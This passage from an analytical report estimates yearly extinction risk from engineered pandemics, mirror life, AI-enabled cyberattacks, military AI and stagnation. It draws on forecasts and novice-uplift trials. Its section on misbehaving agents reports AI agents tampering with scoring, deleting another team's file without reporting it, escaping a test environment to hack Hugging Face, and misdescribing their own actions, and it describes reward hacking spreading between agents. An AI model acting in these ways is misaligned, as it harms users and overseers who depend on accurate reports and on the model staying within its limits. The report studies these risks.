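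Most of that gap comes from different estimates of the chance that an engineered pandemic, once it happens, kills everyone. For 2031–2050, the experts' rate of such pandemics is about seven times the superforecasters', and the chance of extinction accounts for the remaining factor of about 20. No historical record bears directly on that chance, and there were at most 14 experts. Clancy points out that the two groups also overlap a good deal, since the experts' figures are close to those of a superforecaster at the 90th percentile.

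The zeros in the table come from Clancy's assumption that nobody could design a virus capable of causing extinction until the dangerous period begins. This was a cautious choice for his purposes, because it makes delaying that period look as valuable as possible. But it could understate the risk in 2026, and Clancy did not find that today's risk is zero.

Clancy's answer about science also depends on which group's extinction rate he uses. At the experts' rate, pausing science for a year would be worthwhile if humanity's long-run future is worth more than roughly 100–500 years of today's global wellbeing. At the superforecasters' rate, that future would have to be worth more than 20,000–100,000 years. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters.

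### Counting the people who could do it

A forecast of the total rate doesn't show who would release the pathogen. One can instead estimate the number of people or groups able to do it, E, and the chance that each of them does it in a given year, P. If they act independently, the chance that at least one of them does it this year is

1 − (1 − P)^E,

which is close to E × P when the result is small. With 1,000 capable people, each with a one-in-a-million yearly chance, this comes to 0.1%. With 100,000 such people it comes to 9.5%. No individual has become more dangerous, but a hundred times as many people have the means.

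Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, uses this formula to estimate how long civilisations last, hoping to explain why astronomers have found no sign of life elsewhere. A civilisation's chance of surviving y years is (1 − P)^(Ey), so half of all civilisations with the same E and P are gone after about 0.7/(EP) years. Sotos counts a civilisation as ended when it can no longer communicate across space, which could happen long before its last member dies.

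He put the current value of E at about 2, for the leaders of the United States and Russia. To see how high biotechnology might push it, he searched PubMed, a database of medical research, for articles on genetic techniques published between 2008 and 2015. They had 1,555,661 different author names, of which about 180,000 appeared on five or more articles. Sotos had no comparable data for P, and the result depends heavily on it:

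| Capable people (E) | P = 1 in a billion | P = 1 in 10 million | P = 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| 180,000 (frequent authors) | 0.018% | 1.8% | 16% |
| 1.56 million (all authors) | 0.16% | 14% | 79% |

Sotos uses the count of authors to show how many people might quickly learn a dangerous technique if somebody discovered one. He doesn't think that all these authors could end civilisation, and he concedes that far fewer people actually engineer organisms. In one of his examples, E reaches 10,000 and P is 1 in 10 million, so the yearly rate is 0.1% and the chance of disaster reaches 1% within ten years.

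He also allows for growth in E, the number of capable people. At a constant risk of 0.1% a year, the median survival time is about 690 years. If E grows by 2% a year, the median under his formula falls to about 135 years. Exponential growth can't continue forever, but over a century or so a slow spread of skills can matter more than the starting risk.

### Independence, intent and success

The formula requires people to act independently, but attackers may inspire one another or belong to the same movement. If attempts come in clusters of ten and the average number of attempts stays the same, the chance of any attempt in a given year is about a tenth as high. The formula therefore overstates the yearly chance when attempts are clustered, though a year with ten attempts would be more dangerous than a year with one.

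Nobody knows the average P either. Sotos claims that letting P vary around its average would make survival less likely. That is true when P varies from person to person, because one person who is certain to attack is enough to prevent survival. But if everyone has the same unknown P, uncertainty about its value makes survival more likely, for the same reason that averaging two possible extinction rates understates humanity's long-run chances. If 100,000 people are capable, and P is equally likely to be zero or two in a million, the chance of surviving 50 years is about 50%. Using the average P of one in a million would give less than 1%.

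People differ greatly in both skill and intent. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, includes these differences in a model of attacks by individuals and very small groups. The model covers about 150,000 people with PhDs in laboratory biology, 20 million with science or engineering degrees, and 200 million others. On his central estimates, 20% of the PhDs, 1% of the graduates and 0.1% of the others could make a virus in a laboratory. The PhDs are only about 7% of the people with the skill, but they account for about half of the expected attempts because Righetti considers a skilled PhD ten times as likely to try as a skilled graduate. These shares don't account for people the authorities would stop.

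Righetti then considers a scenario in which AI enables another 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps attackers plan. The number of people able to engineer a virus would rise elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000. The yearly chance that an attack causes an epidemic would rise only about sevenfold, from 0.15% (90% range 0.02–1.4%) to 1.0% (0.15–13%), largely because most of the newly capable people are less inclined to try. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the model gave slightly lower median estimates of 0.1% without this AI help and 0.6% with it.

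However, an AI tutor could raise the average P along with E. Becoming dangerous takes years of training, which few people who want to do harm will finish, so most people with the skill wanted to be scientists. If an AI tutor cut the training to months, people could acquire the skill in order to attack. Righetti allows for some of this by doubling the share of skilled non-PhDs who would try. Whether doubling is enough is probably the most important judgement in the model, and there is almost no evidence about it.

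Sotos's least realistic assumption is that every attempt ends civilisation. Clancy cites a 2014 book in which Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that the main obstacle to biological weapons has been the difficulty of the research, more than access to materials. Righetti gives an attack a 20% chance of causing an epidemic, and expects such an epidemic to kill about 2.5 million people, with a range from 100,000 to 10 million (about 0.1% of humanity).

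At Righetti's baseline of 0.15% a year, one in seven of these epidemics would have to kill everyone to match the experts' extinction rate in Clancy's report, which is incompatible with Righetti's range of deaths. Matching the superforecasters' rate would require about one in 900. But Clancy's rates also cover governments and large groups, and a later period with better technology. Most of the extinction risk presumably comes from these larger actors and later technology, not from lone attackers with the tools of 2025.

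### Forecasts of what language models will change

For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters estimated how AI would affect the risk. Large language models are the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The participants gave the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, first with no conditions attached and then under several assumptions. The experts' medians included these:

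| Assumption | Yearly rate |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and on DNA orders | 0.4% |

These are rates of catastrophe, not extinction. An epidemic at the threshold would kill about one person in 80,000, and COVID-19 killed about a hundred times as many people in 2021 alone. Estimating an extinction rate would also require knowing what share of such epidemics would kill everyone. If one in 1,000 did, the baseline would imply an extinction rate of 0.0003% a year. But that share could also change with the assumptions. An AI that only helps people copy known viruses would cause more epidemics of a kind that humanity has survived, so extinction might become only slightly more likely even if epidemics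 became five times as frequent.

Most participants thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' answers then implied a yearly risk of 1.5%, but when the institute surveyed a different group later in 2025, the median was still 0.3%. One explanation is that people told to assume a surprising test score also imagine the practical abilities they expect to come with it, so the actual score seemed less alarming without clear signs of those abilities.

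### Trials with novices

Researchers use "uplift" to mean how much more a person can do with a tool than without it. On written and computer-based tests, the uplift from AI is large. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, notes that o3 did better than 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to language models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, and their scores often approached or exceeded those of experts. The "4.16×" in the paper's abstract is a ratio of odds, so accuracy rose by a factor of about 3.5. The exception was a virology test with long written answers, on which novices scored 0.53 with AI and 0.58 without it, a difference too small to mean much.

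Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helps novices do biology in a real laboratory. Earlier hands-on studies had been short or had ten participants at most. This one had 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, who worked alone on five tasks over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The tasks modelled the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and leading AI models with their safety filters turned off, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI.

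Four people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, but this just missed the usual standard of statistical significance. The AI group also got further through the work, with a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. After pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

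AI may therefore have helped a little, but the trial was too small to tell. Its results do make a very large effect unlikely. The models often gave participants wrong technical details, and both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. People in the AI group found the models less helpful by the end than they had in the second week.

The results surprised forecasters. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* collected predictions from 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before the results came out. The median prediction was that 12% of novices would succeed without AI and 27% with it. Virologists were the least accurate, predicting 30% and 40%, while superforecasters predicted 8% and 16%. This is a modest reason to prefer the superforecasters in Clancy's comparison too, since the experts there may also underestimate how hard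 the work is for other people, but one trial is weak evidence about who is right on extinction.

A trained biologist could probably get more out of the same models than the novices in the trial, because they would spot wrong answers and know which questions to ask. The trial also gave everyone an equipped laboratory and materials. A real attacker would have to obtain these without attracting attention, and the trial did not measure whether AI helps with that.

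Developers judge their newer models to be more capable. Anthropic uses two levels for chemical and biological risk. A model at the lower level, CB-1, could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A model at the higher level, CB-2, could replace the rare experts whose skills limit the development of new weapons. Anthropic placed its 2026 model Claude Mythos 5 at CB-1, but found this much less clear than for earlier models. It thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic reached the same verdict on the later Mythos 5.1, again with some uncertainty.

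These are a company's judgements about its own products, and a higher rating could require more expensive safeguards. Still, they are the best public evidence on models a year newer than those in the trial. The difference between the two levels matters especially for extinction. Humanity has already survived outbreaks of most known pathogens, so a model that only helps with known weapons mainly makes catastrophes more frequent, while one that replaces the experts could help create a pathogen whose effects can't be predicted from past outbreaks.

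### Mirror life

Mirror life, the hypothetical mirror-image organisms that the Lancet commission left out of its review, could one day add to the risk. In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had worked towards creating such life, warned in the journal *Science* that mirror bacteria might evade many of the immune defences of people, animals and plants, and that natural predators might fail to keep them in check. The scientists thought that making a mirror bacterium would take at least a decade, and urged researchers not to try without strong evidence that it would be safe.

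Mirror life therefore adds almost nothing to the yearly extinction rate in 2026, but it could add a lot later. As an invented example, if the technique existed, the chance of a release were 1% a year, and a release had a 1% chance of killing everyone, the extinction risk would be 0.01% a year. That is about 60 times the superforecasters' rate for all engineered pathogens. The tournament took place two years before the warning, so probably few participants considered mirror life.

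Isolated communities might also be less of a safeguard than in an ordinary pandemic if mirror bacteria could spread through soil and damage crops. But the number of capable actors, E, is zero, and creating the first mirror bacterium would take a long, expensive research programme. Governments and funders can keep E at zero by not supporting such a programme, which is far easier than stopping thousands of people from using a skill they already have.

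### Screening, detection and vaccines

Companies that make DNA to order can check each customer and sequence before shipping. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts expected a legal requirement for such screening, combined with safeguards on AI models, to cut the yearly risk from 1.25% to 0.4%, removing nearly nine-tenths of the increase they attributed to AI. The scenario also required leading models to be proprietary, because anyone who can download a model can try to remove its protections. Screening rules would have to apply in all major economies, and they would do little against a government with its own laboratories. Harvard's Belfer Center recommends that the United States require screening of private as well as public orders, along with checks on customers and mandatory reports of suspicious orders.

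If screening fails, somebody has to notice the outbreak early. Sotos writes that scientists must then identify the pathogen and develop a remedy, manufacturers must produce perhaps billions of doses, and health workers must distribute them before the disease has spread too far. Governments also have to decide to act in time. A defence against one pathogen may not work against the next, so he expects that attackers could keep finding new vulnerabilities even if each one were eventually fixed.

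The response to COVID-19 gives some reason for optimism that researchers can turn quickly to a new threat. Clancy cites research showing that about 5% of new scientific papers after May 2020 were about the disease, and that it attracted even more clinical trials than its potential death toll would have predicted. American research funding had earlier shifted quickly towards AIDS and then bioterrorism. The first COVID-19 vaccines arrived within a year, but millions of people had died by then, and a pathogen that could threaten humanity's survival might leave less time.

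Ordinary scientific progress probably won't solve the problem by itself. Clancy considers a programme that gives the world an extra year of scientific progress, which also brings the dangerous period forward by a year. To reduce extinction risk overall, it would have to cut the yearly extinction rate by about 2%, but a typical year of science cuts ordinary mortality by only about 0.26%. Defensive research would therefore need to be much better targeted than science in general, or to come before the dangerous period.

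### Which way the evidence moves the rate

The laboratory trial is evidence against the sharpest increases. Righetti's jump from 0.15% to 1.0% a year requires AI to enable another 10% of science graduates to make a virus. In the trial, the AI group's success rate was 1.4 percentage points lower than the other group's, with a rough 95% range from 9 points lower to 6 points higher. The tasks and participants differed slightly from those in his scenario, but models from mid-2025 were probably well short of his 10% threshold.

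After seeing the results, 65 forecasters answered Parry and colleagues again, and their median estimate of the risk of a large outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Of the 65, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The question covered attacks and accidental releases that killed 100,000 people or cost over $1 trillion. For a hypothetical repeat of the study with newer models, the forecasters' median was 0.7% if 25% of participants succeeded with AI and 5% without, and 1.3% if half of the participants succeeded.

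The forecasters didn't expect such a result soon. Their median forecast for the AI group was 7% in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030. But they had also expected AI to match top virologists only after 2030, and that forecast was at least five years late. They have tended to underestimate how well models do on tests and to overestimate how much this helps a beginner in the laboratory. The second error has offset the first, but it won't for long if models become better at guiding beginners.

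The yearly rate of human-caused epidemics is therefore probably rising, because more people can do the work each year, newer AI models help them more, and the safeguards that experts consider most effective are still incomplete. How much the rate has risen is unclear, but the trial suggests that by mid-2025 AI had raised it by much less than the fivefold increase in the experts' conditional forecasts.

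The yearly risk of extinction is probably moving in the same direction, but the evidence is much weaker. That risk depends less on novices than on whether governments, well-funded groups or trained scientists can create a disease unlike any known one. A laboratory trial in which trained biologists use current AI models on safe stand-in tasks would provide better evidence about this than another trial with undergraduates.

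## How AI short of superintelligence changes the rate

AI short of superintelligence has three effects, each of which changes the yearly rate differently. It can increase or reduce existing dangers, such as nuclear war and human-made viruses. An AI tutor that helps more people make viruses, for example, increases the danger from them. AI also creates new dangers, such as AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) doing things nobody asked for. And because it speeds up research, including research on AI, it can bring superintelligence sooner.

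### A multiplier on each hazard

Let hᵢ be the yearly rate of extinction from hazard i if AI had no effect on it, and let mᵢ be the factor by which AI multiplies that rate. Let a be the yearly rate from AI's own hazards, p the chance that somebody launches superintelligence this year, and q the chance that the launch causes extinction. As long as all the risks are small, the total for the year is

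λ = Σ mᵢhᵢ + a + pq.

The first two terms make up the background rate. The multiplier is above 1 if AI makes a hazard worse and below 1 if AI reduces it. Each disaster should count only once. A pandemic that someone uses AI to engineer counts under the multiplier, but if an AI agent causes a disaster its user didn't want, that counts under *a*.

Here is an example with invented inputs. The nuclear figure matches Grilo's reading of Toby Ord, and the pandemic figure lies between the rates Clancy derived for superforecasters and biosecurity experts.

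| Source of risk | Yearly rate without AI | Multiplier | Yearly rate with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 0.0005% | 1.5 | 0.00075% |
| Engineered pandemics | 0.002% | 2 | 0.004% |
| Other technology | 0.0005% | 0.8 | 0.0004% |
| AI's own hazards | 0 | n/a | 0.001% |
| **Background rate** | **0.003%** | | **0.00615%** |
| Launch of superintelligence (3% × 10%) | 0 | n/a | 0.3% |

AI short of superintelligence roughly doubles the background rate in this estimate, mainly by raising the risk from pandemics. Raising the nuclear risk by half adds only 0.00025 percentage points, because that risk was so small. The launch of superintelligence contributes about 50 times as much as everything else together.

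One multiplier can combine several effects. AI might double the chance that a nuclear war starts, make escalation 1.5 times as likely, and halve the chance that nobody survives the famine that follows. The multiplier for the risk of extinction from nuclear war would then be 2 × 1.5 × 0.5 = 1.5.

Uncertainty about a multiplier also raises the expected rate. If AI is equally likely to halve a hazard or to double it, the average multiplier is 1.25, not 1.

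### Dangers that arrive sooner

Suppose AI's help with research raised this year's chance of a superintelligence launch from 1% to 3%. With a 10% risk of extinction at launch, this year's extinction rate would rise by 0.2 percentage points, far more than the other two effects add in the example. But most of that risk would only have moved from later years. If superintelligence is certain to come eventually and is equally dangerous whenever it comes, launching it ten years sooner leaves the 10% risk unchanged and avoids up to ten years of background risk, or about 0.06%.

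If hurrying raised the risk at launch from 10% to 11%, the increase would be 16 times as large as the saving. An estimate of how AI progress changes total risk therefore depends heavily on whether people can prepare as fast as the technology advances.

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, estimate that human research effort is growing by less than 5% a year and AI's cognitive labour more than 500 times as fast. Once AI's contribution rivals the human one, they expect a century of technological progress in less than a decade. They argue that human thought and institutions probably couldn't keep up, and compare this to living through the past hundred years of invention while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

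If this is right, AI would also bring forward other dangerous inventions. Under the "Russian roulette" model, in which each new technology carries a fixed risk, progress ten times as fast would multiply the yearly risk from new inventions by ten. The total risk from any given set of inventions would stay the same, unless people handled each one worse because they had less time.

### The 2026 expert panel

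The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives estimates of AI's contribution from a survey of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, conducted between 19 May and 10 June 2026. One question was about the chance of an AI-related catastrophe, with the same threshold as in the 2022 tournament of more than 10% of humanity dying within five years.

Participants answered for two possible worlds. In the slow one, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, AI by 2030 matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The table shows the experts' median answers, with average yearly rates calculated from the middle of 2026:

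| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress: cumulative risk | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress: cumulative risk | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| | **2026–2030** | **2031–2050** | **2051–2100** |
| Slow progress: yearly rate | 0.018% | 0.046% | 0.020% |
| Rapid progress: yearly rate | 0.22% | 0.21% | 0.11% |

The institute describes the difference as roughly fivefold, which fits the answers for 2050 and 2100. For 2030 it is more than twelvefold.

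The same people answered for both worlds, so the difference between their answers can't come from comparing optimists with pessimists. It still doesn't fully isolate AI's contribution, and the institute claims only to "partially identify" the extra risk. The slow world also contains AI, so the difference leaves out any risk from that weaker AI. A world with rapid progress might also be more dangerous for other reasons, such as a fiercer race between countries.

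The rapid scenario is also very close to superintelligence, so some of its risk should be attributed to the launch of superintelligence rather than the background rate. The slow scenario up to 2030 is a better guide to AI short of superintelligence. It gives a yearly risk of about 0.018%, or 1 in 5,600, of a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity.

Turning that into an extinction rate requires an estimate of the share of such catastrophes that would kill everybody. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters' median forecast of extinction by 2100 was 11% as high as their forecast of catastrophe, and the experts' was 30% as high. Those ratios give an extinction rate of 0.002–0.005% a year. This is probably too high, because many of the people who expected AI to kill everyone presumably had much more powerful systems in mind. The superforecasters' answers in 2022 implied that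 the rate of extinction from AI before 2030 was only 0.00001% a year.

The panel also estimated the risk from all causes. With rapid progress, the experts' median for a global catastrophe by 2100 was 15%, compared with 10% for an AI-related one. The institute calculated AI's share of the total for each respondent. The median share was 67% with rapid progress and about 30% with slow progress. If 2% is 30% of the total in the slow world, the risk from everything else is about 5% there and 6% in the rapid world, so nearly all of the extra risk counts as AI-related. (This is rough, since medians don't combine exactly.)

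AI may still change other hazards. Some respondents thought AI was becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that they could hardly imagine one without it. They would presumably count a war or pandemic that AI had made more likely as AI-related. Others treated the main non-AI dangers as separate. The panel's figure for AI therefore mixes AI's own hazards with its effect on other hazards, and a forecaster who added it to a full estimate for AI-assisted pandemics would count some disasters twice.

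Forecasters also disagreed about whether a disaster could kill a tenth of humanity, since smaller ones might first prompt governments to act. The median expert gave a 50% chance that by 2030 the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict an AI system's initial release on safety grounds. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension didn't meet the panel's definition of such a restriction, because Anthropic had already released the models.

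The panel thought smaller disasters were far more likely. Experts gave a 62% chance, and superforecasters 70%, that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The experts' estimate is equivalent to about 4% a year. A catastrophe, as the panel defined it, would kill about 16 million times as many people as that 50-death threshold. Most of the direct evidence about AI's effects concerns harm at the lower end of this range.

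### Cyberattacks

AI's ability to attack computer systems has grown quickly. Lyptus Research measured it with 291 tasks, rated by how long each would take a human expert, according to The Decoder. GPT-2, from 2019, could do tasks that take an expert about 30 seconds, and the best models in early 2026 could do tasks that take about three hours. Since 2024 this length has doubled every 5.7 months. Even that rate may be an underestimate, because one model went from 3.1 hours to 10.5 when the researchers let it generate five times as much text.

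AI has also begun to find flaws in the mathematics behind computer security. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described improved attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected any system in use.

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced more serious findings (Anthropic, 2026). While testing unreleased models, each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government and were withholding their methods. The weaknesses don't affect the newer US standards, which were designed to withstand quantum computers, and the companies see no immediate threat to the public. They nevertheless brought forward their own switch to those standards from several years away to the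 first half of 2027.

Criminals and governments may soon have similar abilities. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it without the developer's supervision and try to remove its safeguards. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an October 2026 estimate for the research group Epoch AI, Barry found that the best of these models scored about as well on cyber tests as the best closed models had 6–7 months earlier. At the doubling rate Lyptus measured, that lag means open-weight models can handle attacks a little less than half as long as those the best closed models can handle.

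Other estimates are similar. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), put the lag in cyber ability at 4–7 months, down from 6–10 months through most of 2025. The lag in general ability is shorter. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the best open-weight models 93 days behind on 3 December.

If the cyber lag holds, safeguards on a closed model delay the spread of its abilities by about half a year. If a company released a model with the new cryptographic abilities at the end of 2026, open-weight models might catch up in mid-2027, just as Anthropic and OpenAI finish replacing their own cryptography. Many other organisations will take longer to replace theirs. But a rare mathematical discovery could take much longer to spread than routine hacking skills, because two models with the same overall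 score can have different strengths.

Open-weight models can already do some dangerous work. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, gave one such model security fixes for the Firefox browser that the developers had published but not yet sent to users. For six releases, the model produced a working attack on a flaw that the fixes repaired, for roughly $1,000 each.

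The damage so far has been mostly financial. Losses from cybercrime reported to the FBI doubled from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025. The experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected losses of $46 billion in 2031 with slow AI progress and $70 billion, about 1.5 times as much, with rapid progress. Respondents thought much of the increase would come from fraud using fake videos and personalised messages. Fraud on that scale would do serious harm but wouldn't bring humanity closer to extinction.

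A cyberattack on a power grid or water supply could kill many people, but it is hard to see how one could kill everyone without setting off something else. Cyberattacks could matter much more as a cause of war, for example if an attack on a country's warning systems looked like preparation for a nuclear strike. Most of the extinction risk from cyberattacks therefore belongs in the formula's multiplier on nuclear war, and there is little evidence about how large that part is. Anthropic and OpenAI haven't named the affected algorithms, so outsiders can't tell whether any military system depends on them.

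### AI as a defender

The same skills can close security holes. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that the AI model Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, which contain code that other programs reuse. Claude sometimes first had to patch bugs it found.

Such a proof covers every input within stated limits, while testers try only some of the inputs a program might receive. A separate program checks each step of the proof. These proofs used to take a lot of work, and verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. If AI greatly reduces that work, defenders could remove whole classes of flaws from widely used software, leaving none of those flaws for attackers with better AI to find.

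The guarantees are narrow, though. One is that certain test programs can't crash with a memory error on inputs up to a set size. That wouldn't stop a thief who tricks an employee into revealing a password. And 123 libraries are a small part of the software the world depends on.

The cryptographic findings may also help defenders more than attackers, if organisations replace the weak systems before anyone else learns to break them. Anthropic and OpenAI say they look for such weaknesses partly to give defenders time. The mathematical flaws already existed, so a rival could have found them first and kept them secret.

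Fixing flaws takes longer than finding them. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a wave of critical vulnerabilities in October 2026, known as "Black October", that strained the people who respond to attacks. Lambert takes the strain as a sign that the system was working, because more people were trying to patch the internet. He expects the number of known vulnerabilities to keep rising for a long time before it levels off. The companies that signed an industry letter in August also expected AI attacks to become more frequent and more complicated in the following months, but they pointed to new tools for defence (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

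The cyber multiplier is therefore probably above 1 now but could fall below 1 later. Software contains a limited number of serious flaws, and a fix keeps protecting the organisation that installs it. New code brings new flaws, but AI can check new code too. Systems that nobody updates, including some old industrial equipment, will stay exposed longest.

### Military decisions and weapons

There is much less public evidence about military AI. When the Forecasting Research Institute's respondents gave their informed opinions on what might cause a major harm event, autonomous or AI-assisted military systems came just behind cyberattacks and AI errors in critical infrastructure.

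In Barrett and colleagues' model of accidental nuclear war, AI could raise or lower the risk. It could reduce false alarms by comparing many sensors at once, but leaders who trusted it too much could become more likely to launch in response to the false alarms that remained. If AI removed three-quarters of the false alarms but doubled the chance of a launch after each of the others, the risk of accidental war would halve. If it removed none of them and still doubled that chance, the risk would double. Without data on how officers and leaders behave when an AI system advises them, it isn't clear which effect would be larger.

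A more general worry is that AI could leave leaders too little time to make good decisions. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the past century running at ten times its actual pace. The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum. Kennedy's brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would probably have been "quite different and filled with far more risks". AI could create similar time pressure if it speeds up attacks, intelligence reports and the other side's reactions but not leaders' own thinking.

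During the same crisis, the Soviet naval officer Vasily Arkhipov persuaded a submarine captain, who wrongly believed that war had begun, not to fire a nuclear torpedo. An AI system might have judged the situation correctly from the start, or it might have made the same mistake as the captain with nobody aboard to object.

Autonomous weapons could add to the danger by making wars easier to start, since a government that sends machines risks fewer of its own soldiers. MacAskill and Moorhouse list drone swarms among the new destructive technologies that AI could bring. Swarms could kill enormous numbers of people, but to cause extinction directly they would have to find every remote community and overcome every defence. A more plausible route to extinction is a war between nuclear powers that begins with drones and then escalates. That risk belongs in the nuclear multiplier, and such a war would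 cause extinction only if famine followed and every surviving group failed.

### Agents that misbehave

AI's own hazards, the term *a* in the formula, come partly from agents that pursue a task in ways their users didn't want. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, published by the AI security company Gray Swan, includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant (Faisal 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Cheating includes tampering with the scoring and crossing a boundary to reach a goal. One agent, asked to free up storage space, deleted a large file that another team was still using and filed no report.

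Cheating rates vary widely between models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, also gives rates of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Several open-weight models also had some of the highest rates. A developer can evidently make cheating much rarer, but even the lowest rate would mean 8,000 cheats in a million similar tasks.

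Developers can also hold a model back. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reports that OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026), OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) reports that tests had found the model could go beyond a user's instructions and then describe its actions inaccurately. GPT-6.2 Astra, which had a low cheating rate, came out in November.

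So the checks worked, at least that time, and published rates describe only the models that pass them. But a model can do harm before release. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. OpenAI later admitted it could have reacted sooner. The following month, Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* described a British evaluation in which agents from both companies took unauthorised actions online.

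Few of the reported incidents of AI agents misbehaving did lasting damage. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 reports from users. An AI classifier rated 79% of them negligible or minor and 3.4% severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. Nobody has verified the reports, and people are more likely to post about a dramatic failure than a dull one. Extrapolating to human extinction from incidents such as deleted files would be even less reliable than extrapolating from terrorist bombings, which at least all involve deaths.

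Misbehaviour that spreads between AI agents is more relevant to extinction than separate mistakes, which are unlikely to add up to a global disaster. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated. After an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat, 34% of agents still cheated.

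The habit also carried over to new problems. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A low cheating rate among agents working alone can therefore poorly predict how thousands will behave together. As with bioterrorists who inspire one another, clustering can make the worst incidents much larger without changing the average number of incidents.

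These agents were cutting corners on tasks, not trying to hurt anyone. To cause extinction, agents would also have to gain control of something deadly enough to kill everyone, and keep humans from stopping them long enough to use it. The escape in July and the inaccurate reports by GPT-6.1 Astra are small examples of agents getting past human control. None of the tests measured whether agents could keep evading control while people were determined to stop them. Even Hubinger, who fears extinction within a decade, considers the risk from existing models low.

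## How permanent stagnation could begin, and its rate beside that of extinction

Extinction is permanent from the day it happens, but whether stagnation is permanent depends on the centuries that follow. The yearly rate of permanent stagnation is therefore the entry rate multiplied by the chance that progress never resumes. The entry rate is the chance per year that progress towards technological maturity stops, whatever the cause.

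Nobody has measured either number. As an example, take an entry rate of 0.2% a year, which gives an 18% chance that a stall begins within a century. If the exit rate is a constant x, the chance that a stall lasts at least T years is e^(−xT):

| Exit rate per year | Average length of a stall | Stalls that last 1,000 years | Yearly rate of 1,000-year stalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 years | 0.005% | 1 in 11 million |
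| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 37% | 0.07% |
| 0.01% | 10,000 years | 90% | 0.18% |
| 0.001% | 100,000 years | 99% | 0.2% |

If the yearly chance that a stalled world starts progressing again falls from 1% to 0.01%, stalls of at least a thousand years become about 20,000 times as common. Doubling the yearly chance that a stall begins would only double their number. The rate of such long stalls therefore depends mostly on how hard it is to get out of one.

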